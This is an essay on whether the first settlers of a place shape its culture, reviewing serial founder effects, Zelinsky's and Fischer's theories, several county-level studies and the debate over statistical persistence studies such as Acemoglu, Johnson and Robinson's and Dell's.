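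A trait's spread at the edge of an expansion is also no evidence that it is good for its bearers. *Relaxed Selection During a Recent Human Expansion* (Peischl, Dupanloup and colleagues, 2018) compared 51 French Canadians whose ancestors had lived mostly at the edge with 51 whose ancestors had stayed behind it. The first group were twice as likely to carry two copies of rare and very harmful variants. The difference arose within six to nine generations, though its effect on the population's overall health was limited. A custom could presumably also spread because its holders reached empty land first, and later be mistaken for the reason they prospered.

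### Do languages lose sounds with each founding?

The best-known attempt to find a serial founder effect in culture concerns phonemes, the sounds that distinguish words, such as the *b* and *p* of "bat" and "pat". Atkinson (2011), in *Phonemic Diversity Supports a Serial Founder Effect Model of Language Expansion*, compared the phoneme inventories of 504 languages with their numbers of speakers and their distances from 2,560 possible points of origin. Languages with fewer speakers tended to have fewer phonemes, and inventories shrank with distance from a best-fitting origin in central and southern Africa. After allowing for the number of speakers, distance explained 19 per cent of the variation, against 80 to 85 per cent for genes. Atkinson proposed that successive small founding groups had lost phonemes as people spread out of Africa, and that a similar effect might have limited the cultural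 complexity of societies at the front of the expansion.

The sampling formula cannot explain a loss of phonemes. Anyone who speaks English has nearly every English phoneme, so ten emigrants take the whole set with them. Sounds would have to disappear later, as children in small communities learned the language imperfectly.

Cysouw, Dediu and Moran (2012), in *Comment on "Phonemic Diversity Supports a Serial Founder Effect Model"*, found that account linguistically implausible and criticized Atkinson's data. He had used a coarse summary of each language's phoneme inventory that gave too much weight to vowels and tones. With the detailed counts, his method pointed to two origins, in eastern Africa and the Caucasus. After correction for community size and relatedness, the largest inventories were in North America. When they applied the method to other features of language, the supposed origins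 were scattered over the globe. The link between small communities and small inventories also vanished unless they included languages with more than 100,000 speakers, and communities of that size appeared only with farming, long after people had settled most of the world.

In another 2012 comment, Wang and colleagues reported that raw phoneme counts, without Atkinson's grouping into a few levels, declined with distance from central Asia. Keith Hunley, Claire Bowern and Meghan Healy used a stricter test in *Rejection of a Serial Founder Effects Model of Genetic and Linguistic Coevolution* (2012). A chain of foundings should leave several traces besides a gradient, including a particular pattern of resemblance between groups. They found these traces in genes but mostly not in phonemes, which changed quickly and reflected recent contact between neighbours.

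*A serial founder effect model of phonemic diversity*, a later paper, tries to explain the gradient by the loss of phonemes in thinly settled populations. But this model is of limited use while the gradient itself depends on how one counts. At present, the phoneme evidence gives little reason to think that each founding reduces cultural diversity as it does genetic diversity.

### Mufwene's founder principle

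Founders can still shape a language in another way, because later arrivals learn to speak from the people already there. The linguist Salikoko Mufwene argued this for creoles, languages that formed in colonies where speakers of many languages had to communicate, and that usually took most of their vocabulary from the colonizers. In *The Founder Principle in Creole Genesis* (1996), he proposed that the speech of a colony's founders largely determined the structure of the creole that developed there. He took the principle's name from population genetics.

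In Mufwene's account, many plantation colonies began with small farms, where enslaved Africans lived close to Europeans and did not yet greatly outnumber them. The Africans learned the settlers' ordinary speech, which was mostly regional and working-class. When sugar or rice made large plantations profitable, large numbers of new captives arrived and learned mainly from Africans already there. The people of the first decades therefore had an influence on the colony's speech out of proportion to their number.

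Critics think Mufwene underrates the influence of the later majority. Haitian Creole's vocabulary is overwhelmingly French, but Claire Lefebvre, for example, traces much of its grammar to Fongbe, a West African language. If she is right, the newcomers adopted the founders' words but kept much of their own grammar.

Under the founder principle, founders have an advantage because they arrived first and newcomers need to be understood, not because the founders were a small sample or variety was lost. The need to be understood is unusually strong for language. A captive could hardly take part in anything without learning the local speech, but he could privately keep his old beliefs. The founder principle is therefore better evidence about languages than about values, and whether later arrivals also adopt a region's values requires separate evidence.

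### Where values stop behaving like genes

People inherit their genes once, from two parents, but can learn a value from anyone at any age. A colony that has lost a genetic variant can recover it only through new immigrants or a fresh mutation, whereas it can recover a lost opinion from a letter, a book or a visiting preacher.

Even a little of this traffic would undo most of the effect of sampling. Population geneticists have a standard formula for a small population that exchanges members with a large one, and it also works for opinions. Suppose that in each generation an average of M colonists adopt the view of a random person in the parent society, and that otherwise only chance changes opinions. In the long run, the colony keeps about 1 − 1/(1 + 2M) of the parent society's disagreement. That share is two-thirds with one such colonist per generation and about 95 per cent with ten, almost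 regardless of the colony's size. A serial founder effect in opinions thus requires nearly complete isolation as well as tiny founding parties. The distance Hartz relied on did not isolate the colonies that much, because mail and pamphlets crossed the Atlantic throughout the colonial period.

Quebec shows that a population's values can change greatly without much change in its genes. *Rare variants and founder effect in the Beauce region of Quebec* reports that about 74 per cent of the province's almost nine million people are of French-Canadian origin, descending from 8,000 to 10,000 settlers who came before the British conquest. Their gene pool was much the same before and after the old Catholic order gave way.

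People also choose among values for reasons. Chance could decide between the two strains of bacteria because they succeeded equally well, but colonists may prefer a doctrine because it seems true or suits people with land to clear. Preference can override a chance majority, while the wish to agree with one's neighbours can enlarge it. If everyone in a colony repeatedly consulted three random people and adopted the majority view, a view held by 60 per cent would reach 97 per cent after five rounds. Random sampling alone would need many generations of tiny populations to do the same. The genetic model can therefore underestimate how quickly a colony becomes uniform and overestimate how long it stays uniform.

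The sampling formula does not account for political power. Fifty people in a colony of a thousand can make their religion the only lawful one if they control the charter, the courts and the schools. Dissenters may leave and found another settlement, but they are not a random sample of the colony, because they leave over their opinions. Repeated foundings of this kind could make each settlement more uniform than the last while increasing the differences among settlements.

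## Do a region's first settlers still shape its culture?

Hartz's theory depends on later immigrants adopting the founders' outlook, but he offered little evidence that they do. The geographer Wilbur Zelinsky thought this happened almost everywhere. His "doctrine of first effective settlement", proposed in *The Cultural Geography of the United States* (1973), holds that the first group able to set up a lasting, self-sustaining society in a place is crucial to that place's later culture, "no matter how tiny the initial band of settlers may have been". In the same passage, quoted in Saint-Andre's *The Anglosphere in America*, Zelinsky adds that a few hundred colonists, or even a few score, can matter more to a place than tens of thousands of immigrants a few generations later.

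The word "effective" in Zelinsky's doctrine of first effective settlement excludes failures such as Walter Raleigh's colony on the Carolina coast, but it also makes the doctrine hard to refute. Several thousand people lived in the Dutch colony of New Netherland when the English took it in 1664. Someone who found little Dutch influence in modern New York could conclude either that the doctrine had failed there or that the Dutch settlement had never been effective. "First" can include later arrivals, because Zelinsky applied the doctrine to land from which invaders had driven the earlier inhabitants as well as to empty land.

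Zelinsky compared the early settlers' influence to founder effects in biology, but he attributed it to selective migration. Most of the people who crossed the Atlantic were young, and more were men than women. Congregationalists, Presbyterians, Quakers and Mennonites were far more common among them than in the countries they left.

### Fischer's four migrations

The best-known history of this kind is *Albion's Seed* (1989), by the American historian David Hackett Fischer. He argued that four groups of migrants, each from a different part of Britain, brought distinct cultures to colonial America.

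| Migrants | Years | Main origin | Destination | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puritans | 1629–1641 | East Anglia | New England | 21,000 |
| Royalist gentry and their indentured servants | 1642–1675 | Southern England | Virginia | 40,000–50,000 |
| Quakers | 1675–1725 | North Midlands | Delaware Valley | 23,000 |
| Borderers, including the Scots-Irish | 1717–1775 | Northern Britain and Ulster | Appalachian backcountry | 250,000 |

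Fischer compared the four cultures on two dozen kinds of custom, including speech, house-building, child-rearing and the treatment of rank. He thought they differed even over what freedom meant. For the Puritans, it was a community's liberty to order itself by God's law, and for the Virginia gentry it was the freedom to rule others without being ruled. Quakers saw it as a liberty that each person owed to everyone else, and borderers as the right to be left alone. Fischer wrote that fewer than a fifth of Americans in his day had any British ancestors, yet he thought the four cultures still shaped the country's regions and politics. If he was right, most of the people who carry on these cultures must descend from later arrivals.

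The journalist Colin Woodard popularized the idea in *American Nations* (2011), which divides North America into eleven rival regional cultures. He drew the borders from his own reading of history, so his map illustrates the doctrine but can't test it.

Economists have tended to admire Fischer. Bazzi and Fiszbein's survey *When Do Migrants Shape Culture?* (2025) calls his argument compelling. Historians were less sure. Charles Joyner thought the book stunning but found its folk cultures curiously static, and Gordon McKinney complained that the chapters on Appalachia relied on old sources and denied that the region had changed. Jack Sosin objected that some of Fischer's generalizations rested on a single study or episode. James Horn, a specialist on early Virginia, doubted that its settlers had brought one "cavalier" culture with them. Most were poor servants from many parts of England, and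 few were gentry. Fischer's account of Virginia therefore requires a small elite to have imposed its ways on everyone else, which is a claim more about power than about who arrived first.

Zelinsky reviewed the book unfavourably in 1991, accusing Fischer of ignoring the work of historical geographers and of trying to explain all of American history by a single factor. The second complaint is surprising because Zelinsky's own doctrine gives a region's first settlers a lasting influence on its culture.

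The largest omission in Fischer's book is the people who weren't British. At the first census, in 1790, enslaved people made up about 39 per cent of Virginia's population, and many of them had ancestors who arrived before those of most white Virginians. Mancall's review, *The Multicultural Origins of British America*, makes the gap plain by pairing the book with a collection of essays on the peoples at the margins of the empire. Fischer planned a second volume on the plantations, and in 2022 he published *African Founders*, on what enslaved people contributed to American culture. If Africans were founders too, the four British migrations can't account for everything the early South passed on.

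Fischer's method also gives a historian two dozen kinds of custom to choose from, and some will nearly always match an English region. A match in 1700 is no evidence that the custom survived until 1900. The tests that follow use counts, so they are easier to check.

### Why newcomers need not change a place

Arithmetic can show how a founding culture might outlast the founders' descendants. The following model is only an illustration, with made-up numbers. Suppose that in each generation newcomers replace a share m of a region's people, and that a share a of the newcomers' children adopt the founding culture. The children of everyone else keep whatever culture their parents had. If x is the share of people who hold the founding culture, its value in the next generation is

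x′ = (1 − m)x + ma.

The share x stops changing when it equals a. The distance between x and a is multiplied by 1 − m each generation, so x approaches a however many newcomers arrive, and heavier immigration only speeds this up.

When m is 0.2, newcomers replace a fifth of the population every generation. The table shows a region where everyone starts with the founding culture.

| Generations | 90 per cent of newcomers' children adopt it (a = 0.9) | None do (a = 0) |
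|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| In the long run | 0.90 | 0 |

The last column also gives the share of people whose families have been there from the beginning, ignoring intermarriage. After ten generations, or about 250 years, that share is 11 per cent in both cases, but with strong assimilation 91 per cent of people still hold the founders' culture. Zelinsky's doctrine therefore depends on a being high, in which case his tens of thousands of later immigrants could matter very little.

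First names give a rough idea of how far immigrants to the United States assimilated. *Cultural Assimilation during the Age of Mass Migration* (Abramitzky, Boustan and Eriksson, 2016) uses two million census records to follow the names that immigrants gave their children. The longer the parents had been in the country, the less foreign the names became, until they had closed half the gap with the native-born. The measure is only rough because it describes the immigrants themselves, and their children may have gone further. Names are also easy to change, and Bazzi and Fiszbein cite work by Vasiliki Fouka showing that German immigrants changed theirs under pressure in the early twentieth century. Immigrants copied their neighbours rather than the colonial founders, and many of those neighbours' families had arrived after the founding.

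Treating a as fixed is the model's most doubtful assumption, since people are more likely to adopt a culture that most of their neighbours share. If instead each newcomer's child consults three random people in the region and follows the majority, as in the previous section's example, then a equals x²(3 − 2x). The founding culture then slowly recovers to include everyone if it has more than half the population, and dies out if it has less. In this version, coming first protects the founders' culture only while it has a majority, and one sudden wave of immigrants could end its influence permanently.

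### Women's work in new counties

*Settlers and Norms*, a working paper by the economist Joanne Haddad (2023), tests Zelinsky's doctrine directly by comparing two kinds of American county. Legislatures created counties as settlement advanced, and 324 of those created between 1840 and 1940 consisted entirely of land that had belonged to no county before. Nearly all the others came from splitting or recombining existing counties. Both kinds averaged between 6,000 and 7,000 people at their first census, but the split counties were almost four times as densely settled. Haddad reasoned that the first residents should have left a mark only on the counties formed on new land, because the split counties already had institutions and customs for newcomers to fit into.

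She studied women's participation in the labour force. For each county she took the first census after its creation, on average about six years later, and recorded where the residents had been born. About 64 per cent came from other states, 21 per cent from the same state and 15 per cent from abroad. She counted the foreign-born as coming from a culture favourable to women's work if women's participation in their country of birth was above the median. She counted Americans from other states the same way if their home state let women control property and earnings. She then compared counties created in the same state and decade, allowing for differences in climate, land and the make-up of the population.

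In new counties where the share of foreign settlers from high-participation countries was 10 percentage points larger, women's participation was about 0.7 of a point higher at the first census, when the average was 11 per cent. About a hundred years after a county's creation, the same difference in settlers still went with participation about 0.2 of a point higher. Haddad found no link in the split counties at either date. There were more split counties than new ones, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the difference.

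The link at the first census is unsurprising. Haddad also found that immigrant women from high-participation countries were more likely to work in America, so a county with more of them would have had more working women even if they influenced nobody else. Her case for a founder effect depends on the link a century later, which is very small.

Opinion surveys from the late twentieth century support Haddad. In counties whose early foreign settlers had come more from high-participation countries, respondents were about 28 per cent more likely to say that husband and wife should both contribute to the household's income, and about 14 per cent less likely to say that a woman's place is in the home. The settlers' origins did not predict how many men worked, so Haddad thinks she is measuring norms about women and not general prosperity. However, including settlers' age, literacy and family circumstances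 greatly changed the result based on American women's property rights.

Haddad also repeated the exercise with the people who lived in each new county 10, 20 and up to 80 years after its creation. Their origins did not predict women's work, either at the time or a century after the founding. Zelinsky's doctrine implies this result, but it fits poorly with the evidence that immigrant women kept the working habits of their home countries. If a county took in many women from high-participation countries in its fortieth year, women's work there should have risen at least slightly, whatever the founders had believed. Her measure may be too coarse to detect a small influence from later settlers.

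Settlers with liberal views might also have chosen counties that already had jobs for women. To deal with this, Haddad used European weather, since bad seasons drove people to emigrate for reasons unrelated to any American county. She combined the emigration predicted by the weather with each county's age. This left the estimate for the first census about the same and more than doubled the estimate for a century later. But the weather predicts how many Europeans left in a given decade, not whether they came from countries where many women worked, so this method can't cleanly separate the settlers' norms from the other effects of a large European intake. The study also has the faults common to persistence studies, which the next section covers.

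*Settlers and Norms* also shows that counties with more people from a particular country in 1850 kept receiving more people from that country in every census examined up to 1930. The founders' norms could therefore have survived because like-minded people kept arriving. In the model, newcomers who already share the founding culture raise *a* even if no one assimilates, and a culture that depends on them would weaken if they stopped coming. Haddad acknowledges that later settlers may matter in this way.

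### Eighty years of first names

Haddad followed only one trait, in young counties. A study of first names covers the whole country and doesn't need to assume where its cultural regions lie. Parents pass on naming customs within families and communities, and they choose children's names without legal or market pressure. Zelinsky had compared men's names in sixteen eastern counties in 1790 and 1968, and identified New England, a Midland region and the South.

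Jaworski and Kimbrough (2026), in *The Emergence of Regional Cultures in the United States*, applied the idea to complete census records from 1850, 1880 and 1930. They described each county by the share of its white residents who had each name, out of 26,438 different names in 1850 and 41,594 in 1930. An algorithm then merged the counties with the most similar shares, step by step, into a few large groups. The algorithm used no information about location or history, yet the groups formed connected blocks on the map.

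With two groups, the country divided into North and South in all three years. The border lay closer to the limits of settlement by people from different colonial regions than to the line between free and slave states. New England, the Mid-Atlantic and Appalachia appeared separately when there were seven groups. Jaworski and Kimbrough consider the map consistent with Fischer's account.

They also counted how many counties stayed on the same side of the North–South division. Between 1880 and 1930, 94 per cent did, despite railways, factories and mass immigration. Between 1850 and 1930, only 67 per cent did, which is more than the 50 per cent that chance alone would produce with two groups of equal size.

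The two figures together suggest when the division formed. Jaworski and Kimbrough had 1,344 counties for 1850 and 2,054 for 1880. If the comparisons cover all of them, about 440 counties were on different sides in 1850 and 1930, but only about 120 changed sides after 1880. At least 320 of the 1850 counties, nearly a quarter, must therefore have changed sides between 1850 and 1880. The algorithm may account for some of these changes, since it can place a county between two regions in either one. But much of the stable map of 1880 seems to have formed in the mid-nineteenth century, when many of these counties had been settled for generations. Jaworski and Kimbrough also found that names in counties west of the Mississippi became more northern as settlement advanced.

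This study also can't observe a founding, because by 1850 more than two centuries had passed since the Puritans landed. The map of names matches the map of colonial settlement, but later causes that followed the same lines could also explain the match. Migration is one of them. Jaworski, Kimbrough and Saito (2024), in *How Important Are Cultural Frictions for Internal Migration?*, found that the cost of travel explained far more about where nineteenth-century Americans moved than cultural distance did. People who go where travel is cheap will mostly settle near others from their own region, and that alone would extend the old divisions westward.

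*Cross correlations of the American baby names* (2014), a study of names by state, found a split in baby names between North and South that was stable from the early twentieth century but broke down in the century's last decades. Some Atlantic and Pacific states then formed a group distinct from the states between them. Economic change could weaken or preserve such divisions. Fouka and Serlin's *Industry and Identity* (2024), a study of names and migration in nineteenth-century England and Wales, points out that moving for work can lead people to adopt a common identity, but that development may also preserve local cultures by giving people less reason to leave home. How long a regional naming custom lasts may therefore depend on who moves later as well as on who settled first.

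Other traits still divide the United States by region, but the divisions don't necessarily go back to white founders. *American cultural regions mapped through the lexical analysis of social media* (2022) used the vocabulary of Twitter posts to identify five regions, one of which closely matches the counties with relatively large African American populations. The names study left African Americans out because early censuses had counted them badly, so it could not have detected this region, one of the clearest cultural regions in the country today.

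### Herders and honour

The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett traced violence in the American South to a specific group of founders. They argued that the region has a "culture of honour", in which a man must answer an insult with force, and that herders from the borders of Britain brought it to the southern backcountry. Herds are easy to steal, so where courts are weak, a herder benefits from being known as dangerous. In an experiment published in 1996, an accomplice bumped into male students in a corridor and insulted them. Students who had grown up in the South showed a larger rise in stress hormones than northerners. This shows a regional difference among some students, but not where it came from.

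In *A History of Violence* (2014), Pauline Grosjean used the 1790 census to estimate where Scots and Scots-Irish settlers lived, then compared this with recent homicide rates. In the American South, counties with more of these settlers had higher rates of homicide by white offenders two centuries later, especially where herding had been common and early institutions weak. She found no such link outside the South.

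Borderers presumably brought the same customs wherever they settled, but their settlement is linked to lasting violence only in the South, so their culture alone can't explain the violence. One explanation is that courts and sheriffs in the North soon made private revenge pointless, while southern institutions left it useful long enough to become a habit. But the law was weak in the South for reasons, including slavery, that could themselves have encouraged violence among white men of any ancestry. Grosjean's comparison within the South only partly answers this objection, because borderers settled disproportionately in hilly, remote country.

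### When later arrivals change a place

Bazzi and Fiszbein describe several cases in which later arrivals changed a place that already had a settled culture. Such cases would be rare if the first settlers' influence were as strong as Zelinsky claimed. Bazzi and Fiszbein distinguish migrants who assimilate, those who keep their own ways and those who influence their neighbours. They think migrants influence their neighbours only if they hold strongly to a distinctive culture and have some power in the place they move to.

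The German "Forty-Eighters", political refugees from the failed revolutions of 1848, were few and arrived after the country's institutions were long established. But they were educated and politically committed, and they founded newspapers and civic groups that could reach people who had never met them. Under Zelinsky's doctrine, a small group can have a large effect only if it comes first.

White southerners are the most thoroughly studied case. *The Confederate Diaspora* (Bazzi, Ferrara, Fiszbein and colleagues, 2023) traces those who left the defeated Confederacy for the North and West after the Civil War. Places that received more of these migrants later had more Confederate monuments, more chapters of white supremacist organizations such as the Ku Klux Klan and more racial violence. Former slaveholders had a particularly large effect, because many became mayors, judges and police officials.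 The migrants' influence was strongest in frontier communities that had no established culture or institutions, which is the condition Zelinsky and Haddad emphasize. They were not always the first settlers, but they came early enough to hold office while the local rules were still forming.

In the twentieth century, millions more white southerners moved to places such as California and the industrial Midwest, long after the founding generation had died and local institutions were well established. *The Other Great Migration* (2023), by the same group of economists, found that counties with more of these migrants became more conservative and shifted towards the Republican Party. The migrants' own votes explain only part of the change. They also built evangelical churches, supported conservative radio and married into local families, and their neighbours became more conservative too.

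The simple model can't represent this, because its founding culture loses ground only when newcomers replace people. Suppose that, in addition, a share b of the children in families that hold the founding culture adopt the newcomers' ways each generation. The founding culture's long-run share then falls from a to ma/(m + b − mb). With m at 0.2 and a at 0.9, as before, and b at only 0.05, the long-run share is 0.75 instead of 0.90. The number of newcomers now affects the long-run share as well as how fast the population reaches it.

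## How good is the evidence that colonial institutions last for centuries?

Haddad's comparison of American counties is a persistence study, which statistically links a historical event or institution to outcomes long afterwards. Economists have published many of these since 2000, linking modern incomes to medieval self-government, women's employment to the ancient use of the plough, and distrust among Africans to the slave trade. They usually find places that differed centuries ago and check whether those places still differ in some related way today.

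Colonizers did not hand out institutions at random, so a lasting difference between two places doesn't show that an old institution caused it. Good soil, for example, might have attracted a better government to a colony and also made it rich directly. Economists mainly deal with this problem in two ways. They look for an instrumental variable, something that changed the institution but could not have affected the modern outcome in any other way, or they compare neighbouring places on either side of an old administrative boundary, which should be alike in everything except the institution. The best-known example of each method concerns colonial rule, and researchers have since used similar methods to study company rule and religious missions.

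### Settler deaths and modern incomes

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), used disease as their instrumental variable. They argued that where Europeans could live safely, they settled in large numbers and insisted on secure property and limits on government. Where disease killed them, a few officials ran an "extractive" state to send wealth home. In the Belgian Congo of the 1920s and 1930s, for example, taxes on Africans approached 60 per cent of their income. The paper argued that both kinds of institutions outlasted independence and still affect how secure property is, and therefore how rich the country is.

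Europeans knew the risk of death at the time. The Pilgrims chose North America over Guyana because so many settlers died in Guyana. A British committee rejected an island in the Gambia River as too deadly even for convicts, and the government sent them to Australia instead.

Acemoglu and his colleagues collected death rates for European soldiers, sailors and bishops stationed in the colonies between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries. They compared these with how well each country protected investors' property from seizure between 1985 and 1995, scored from 0 to 10. The table divides the 64 former colonies in their main sample into four groups by death rate. The incomes are geometric means in dollars, adjusted for local prices.

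| Yearly deaths per 1,000 Europeans | Countries | European share of population, 1900 | Protection of property | Income per person, 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 14 | 32% | 7.9 | $7,300 |
| 65 to 78 | 18 | 26% | 6.5 | $4,400 |
| 78 to 280 | 17 | 8% | 6.0 | $2,300 |
| 280 or more | 15 | 0.5% | 5.9 | $1,300 |

The method assumes that settler deaths affected modern income only through institutions. The healthiest group is about 5.5 times as rich as the deadliest and scores 2 points higher on the index. On that assumption, the 2 points must account for the whole income gap, so each point multiplies income by the square root of 5.5, or about 2.3. Chile scores 2.2 points higher than Nigeria, so by this rough estimate Nigeria would be about six and a half times as rich if it had Chile's institutions.

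Acemoglu and colleagues used data from all 64 individual countries in their sample to estimate that improving Nigeria's institutions to Chile's level could raise Nigeria's income as much as sevenfold in the long run. Chile was more than eleven times as rich as Nigeria. An earlier version of the paper, *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2000), attributed about three-quarters of the income differences among former colonies to institutions.

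Suppose b is the effect of settler deaths on institutions, a is the effect of institutions on income, and c is any effect that the deaths, or whatever caused them, had on income by another route. Comparing incomes across death rates gives ab + c, and dividing by b to estimate a gives a + c/b. This equals a only if c is zero, an assumption economists call the exclusion restriction.

This assumption would fail if the diseases that killed settlers also make people poor today. Acemoglu and his colleagues argue that malaria and yellow fever, which caused most of the deaths, did far less harm to local adults, who had acquired immunity. Local troops in the British army died at annual rates of 11 per 1,000 in Bengal and 13 in Madras, while British troops there died at rates between 70 and 170. But soldiers had already survived childhood, so their death rates don't count the children whom malaria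 killed. The economists also found that their estimate changed little when they controlled for present-day malaria, infant mortality and the share of people with European ancestors. This supports the assumption, but settler deaths could still be linked to present-day income in ways they hadn't thought of or couldn't measure.

Even if the theory is right, the founders' beliefs explain very little. Acemoglu and his colleagues reject the view that British colonies prospered because they inherited British law and culture. In their account, a colony's institutions depended on whether Europeans could safely live there, so the same government could build very different states. The British supported grain prices in Kenya, where European farmers were influential, but depressed the price that African farmers received for cocoa in Ghana, where there were few European farmers. Hartz thought that colonies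 differed because different people had founded them, whereas on this theory the same founders would have behaved differently in a different climate.

### The dispute over the death rates

Albouy (2012), in a comment also titled *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, argued that the death rates were not good enough for this purpose. Acemoglu and his colleagues had assigned 36 of the 64 countries a rate from another country, often on mistaken or conflicting evidence. They had also combined rates for labourers, bishops and soldiers. Many of the soldiers were on campaign, when they die faster than in barracks. Albouy thought the groups had been mixed in a way that favoured the hypothesis. Once he allowed for these problems, the link between settler deaths and modern institutions became fragile, and many of his estimates of the effect of institutions on income had infinite confidence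 intervals, meaning the data put no limit on how large or small the effect might be.

The interval can be infinite because the estimate is calculated by dividing by b, the effect of settler deaths on institutions. If the data can't rule out that b is zero, the division can give almost any result. In the table, for example, income falls by about 40 per cent between the two deadliest groups while the index falls by only 0.1, so the same calculation would imply that each point on the index multiplies income by a factor in the hundreds. Between the two healthiest groups, the factor is about 1.4. The real analysis pools all the countries, so it is much steadier, and another measure of institutions, the limits on the head of government's power in 1990, does keep falling between the two deadliest groups. Even so, the estimate depends heavily on a few contrasts between very healthy and very unhealthy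 colonies.

In *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further*, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2012) replied that Albouy wanted to discard all of Latin America and much of Africa, almost 60 per cent of their sample, despite plenty of specific evidence on how Europeans had fared there. They also said that he had inconsistently decided which death rates came from military campaigns, and that modest corrections undermined his results. When they limited the influence of the most extreme death rates, they found that the relationship grew stronger and survived even extreme versions of his criticisms.

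Neither side can recover death rates that nobody recorded. There is little doubt that colonies that were healthy for Europeans now tend to be richer and to protect property better. The sevenfold estimate is much less secure, and the economists Gregory Casey and Marc Klemp give a separate reason to reduce it. The institutions of two colonies may have differed more in the past than they do now, in which case dividing the income difference by the smaller modern difference in institutions exaggerates the effect of each point. Voth (2020), in the survey *Persistence*, reports that their correction cuts the main coefficient by 45 per cent, which would turn a sevenfold gain into roughly a threefold one.

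Doubts about the paper resurfaced when the three economists received the Nobel prize in economics in 2024. In a blog post, *Controversy over recently honored claims in the paper The Colonial Origins* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman reported a colleague's view that the data could be made to support almost any theory. He added that this wouldn't make the paper's theory wrong, and that he had not looked into the paper himself. The pattern in the table would also appear if settlers' schooling or trade with Europe had made the healthy colonies rich, and wealth had then led to secure property.

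### A boundary in the Andes

Melissa Dell's *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010) compares neighbouring areas instead of whole countries. From 1573 to 1812, the Spanish made native communities in a defined area of what are now Peru and Bolivia send a seventh of their adult men to work in the silver mines of Potosí and the mercury mines of Huancavelica. Communities just inside the boundary of this forced labour system, called the mita, had to send workers, while those just outside did not.

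If the land and people on the two sides were otherwise alike, a sudden difference at the boundary must come from the mita. Dell compared households within 100 kilometres of the boundary on either side, allowing for altitude, slope, distance from it and household make-up. Kelly (2019) re-examined the comparison in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* and reports that consumption was 28 per cent lower inside the mita area. Stunting was also more common among children there.

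Dell attributed the gap mainly to land ownership and public goods. Outside the mita boundary, Spanish settlers established haciendas, large private estates. Inside it, the colonial state discouraged them because their owners would have competed with the mines for labour. The hacienda owners had secure title to their land and enough political influence to get roads built. The communities inside the boundary had neither, and they still have poorer roads and more subsistence farmers. If Dell is right, the mita's most lasting effect was to keep out a class of landowners whom historians often blame for Latin America's poverty.

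This account doesn't depend on death rates copied from other countries, and it follows the same places for two centuries. But there is only one mita boundary. Villages near each other tend to be similarly rich or poor for many reasons, so any line drawn across the Andes would probably have richer villages on one side.

### Significant results from random maps

The economic historian Morgan Kelly tested how often such coincidences would look like discoveries. Researchers usually judge a result by its t statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. If there were no real effect, the t statistic should be above 2 or below −2 only about 5 per cent of the time, so researchers call a result in that range significant. Persistence studies often report t statistics of 4 or 5, which seem far too large to be due to chance.

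The 5 per cent false-positive rate holds only if each place is a separate piece of evidence. Kelly scattered 200 imaginary towns over a square and gave each town two values, one from each of two unrelated random maps. On each map, nearby towns had similar values, as they do in reality. He then tested whether one set of values predicted the other. When the similarity between towns largely faded within a tenth of the square's width, about 20 per cent of the trials gave a t statistic above 2. When it took three-tenths of the width to fade, nearly half did, and about a quarter gave one above 3.

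He pictures each town's income as its height above sea level. Rich towns have rich neighbours, so the map is a landscape of broad hills and valleys. Any other feature that varies smoothly, such as medieval trials for heresy, forms a similar landscape. When two landscapes have only a few hills each, the hills in one will often line up by chance with the hills or valleys in the other. The 200 towns might amount to only a handful of independent observations.

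Comparisons across a boundary did no better. With 200 random towns and a line down the middle of the square, half the random maps produced a t statistic above 2. With the real locations of Dell's towns, which are clustered, half produced one above 7.5. Kelly also generated random maps of consumption with the same average and spread as Dell's data, and 70 per cent showed a gap of at least 28 per cent between the two sides, in either direction. Households inside the old boundary did consume less, but the simulations make it much harder to be sure that the mita was the reason.

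Kelly applied similar tests to 27 well-known persistence studies and judged only about a quarter of them robust. The link between settler deaths and modern property protection was among the better performers. When he replaced the death rates with a random map, the map almost never explained the property protection index better than the death rates did. But when he replaced the index with a random map, settler deaths still predicted the random values at the 5 per cent significance level in about 41 per cent of trials, using the middle of the three distances he tried for how far nearby places resemble each other. His tests also took the death rates as given, so they don't address Albouy's objection.

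### What survives correction?

Hans-Joachim Voth, an economist at the University of Zurich and co-author of two of the studies that Kelly tested, called most of the problem a "myth". He mainly objected that Kelly had tested the first and simplest calculation in each paper. Economists usually begin with a basic relationship and then add controls for geography, which remove much of the resemblance between neighbours.

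Voth showed the difference this makes with a study by Sascha Becker and Ludger Woessmann, who found that Protestant counties in nineteenth-century Prussia were more literate. In the simplest version, random maps predicted literacy better than Protestantism did 56 per cent of the time. With the controls from the original paper, including each county's district, that fell to 1 per cent. Voth also objected that Kelly had tested only one of the five measures of Nazi-era antisemitism in Voth's own study of medieval pogroms, and that the others did better.

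Kelly's *Understanding Persistence* (2020) applied three basic checks for broad geographical trends to 25 studies. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results lost their statistical significance.

The most thorough test is Conley and Kelly's *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2024), published in the *Journal of International Economics* in 2025. They examined 30 studies, using versions of the calculations with the full set of controls, which answers Voth's main complaint. In 11 of the 30, allowing for broad regional trends was enough to remove the significant result. Conley and Kelly then described each map's geography more flexibly and treated the places as belonging to a few large blocks, usually four, rather than as hundreds of separate observations. After that, two of the 30 results were significant at the 5 per cent level, and two more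 at the 10 per cent level. When they estimated the effect separately within each block, it ran in the opposite direction in at least one block in two-thirds of the studies.

A method that relies on about four blocks will miss many real effects, because only effects that are large and consistent across the blocks pass the test. Allowing for regions also excludes relevant evidence. Acemoglu and his colleagues were trying to explain, among other things, why Africa is poorer than other continents, and much of the evidence for their answer is lost when countries are compared only with others in the same region. Conley and Kelly write that history's legacies may be overwhelming or trivial, and that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand".

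Voth agrees with the critics that selective publication is also a problem. A researcher with dozens of historical variables and dozens of modern outcomes can try hundreds of combinations, and one in twenty will look significant by chance. Few economists publish the failures. For example, Voth knows of no paper showing that places that burned more witches have more traditional views of women today, possibly because researchers looked and found nothing, though such a link would be easy to argue for.

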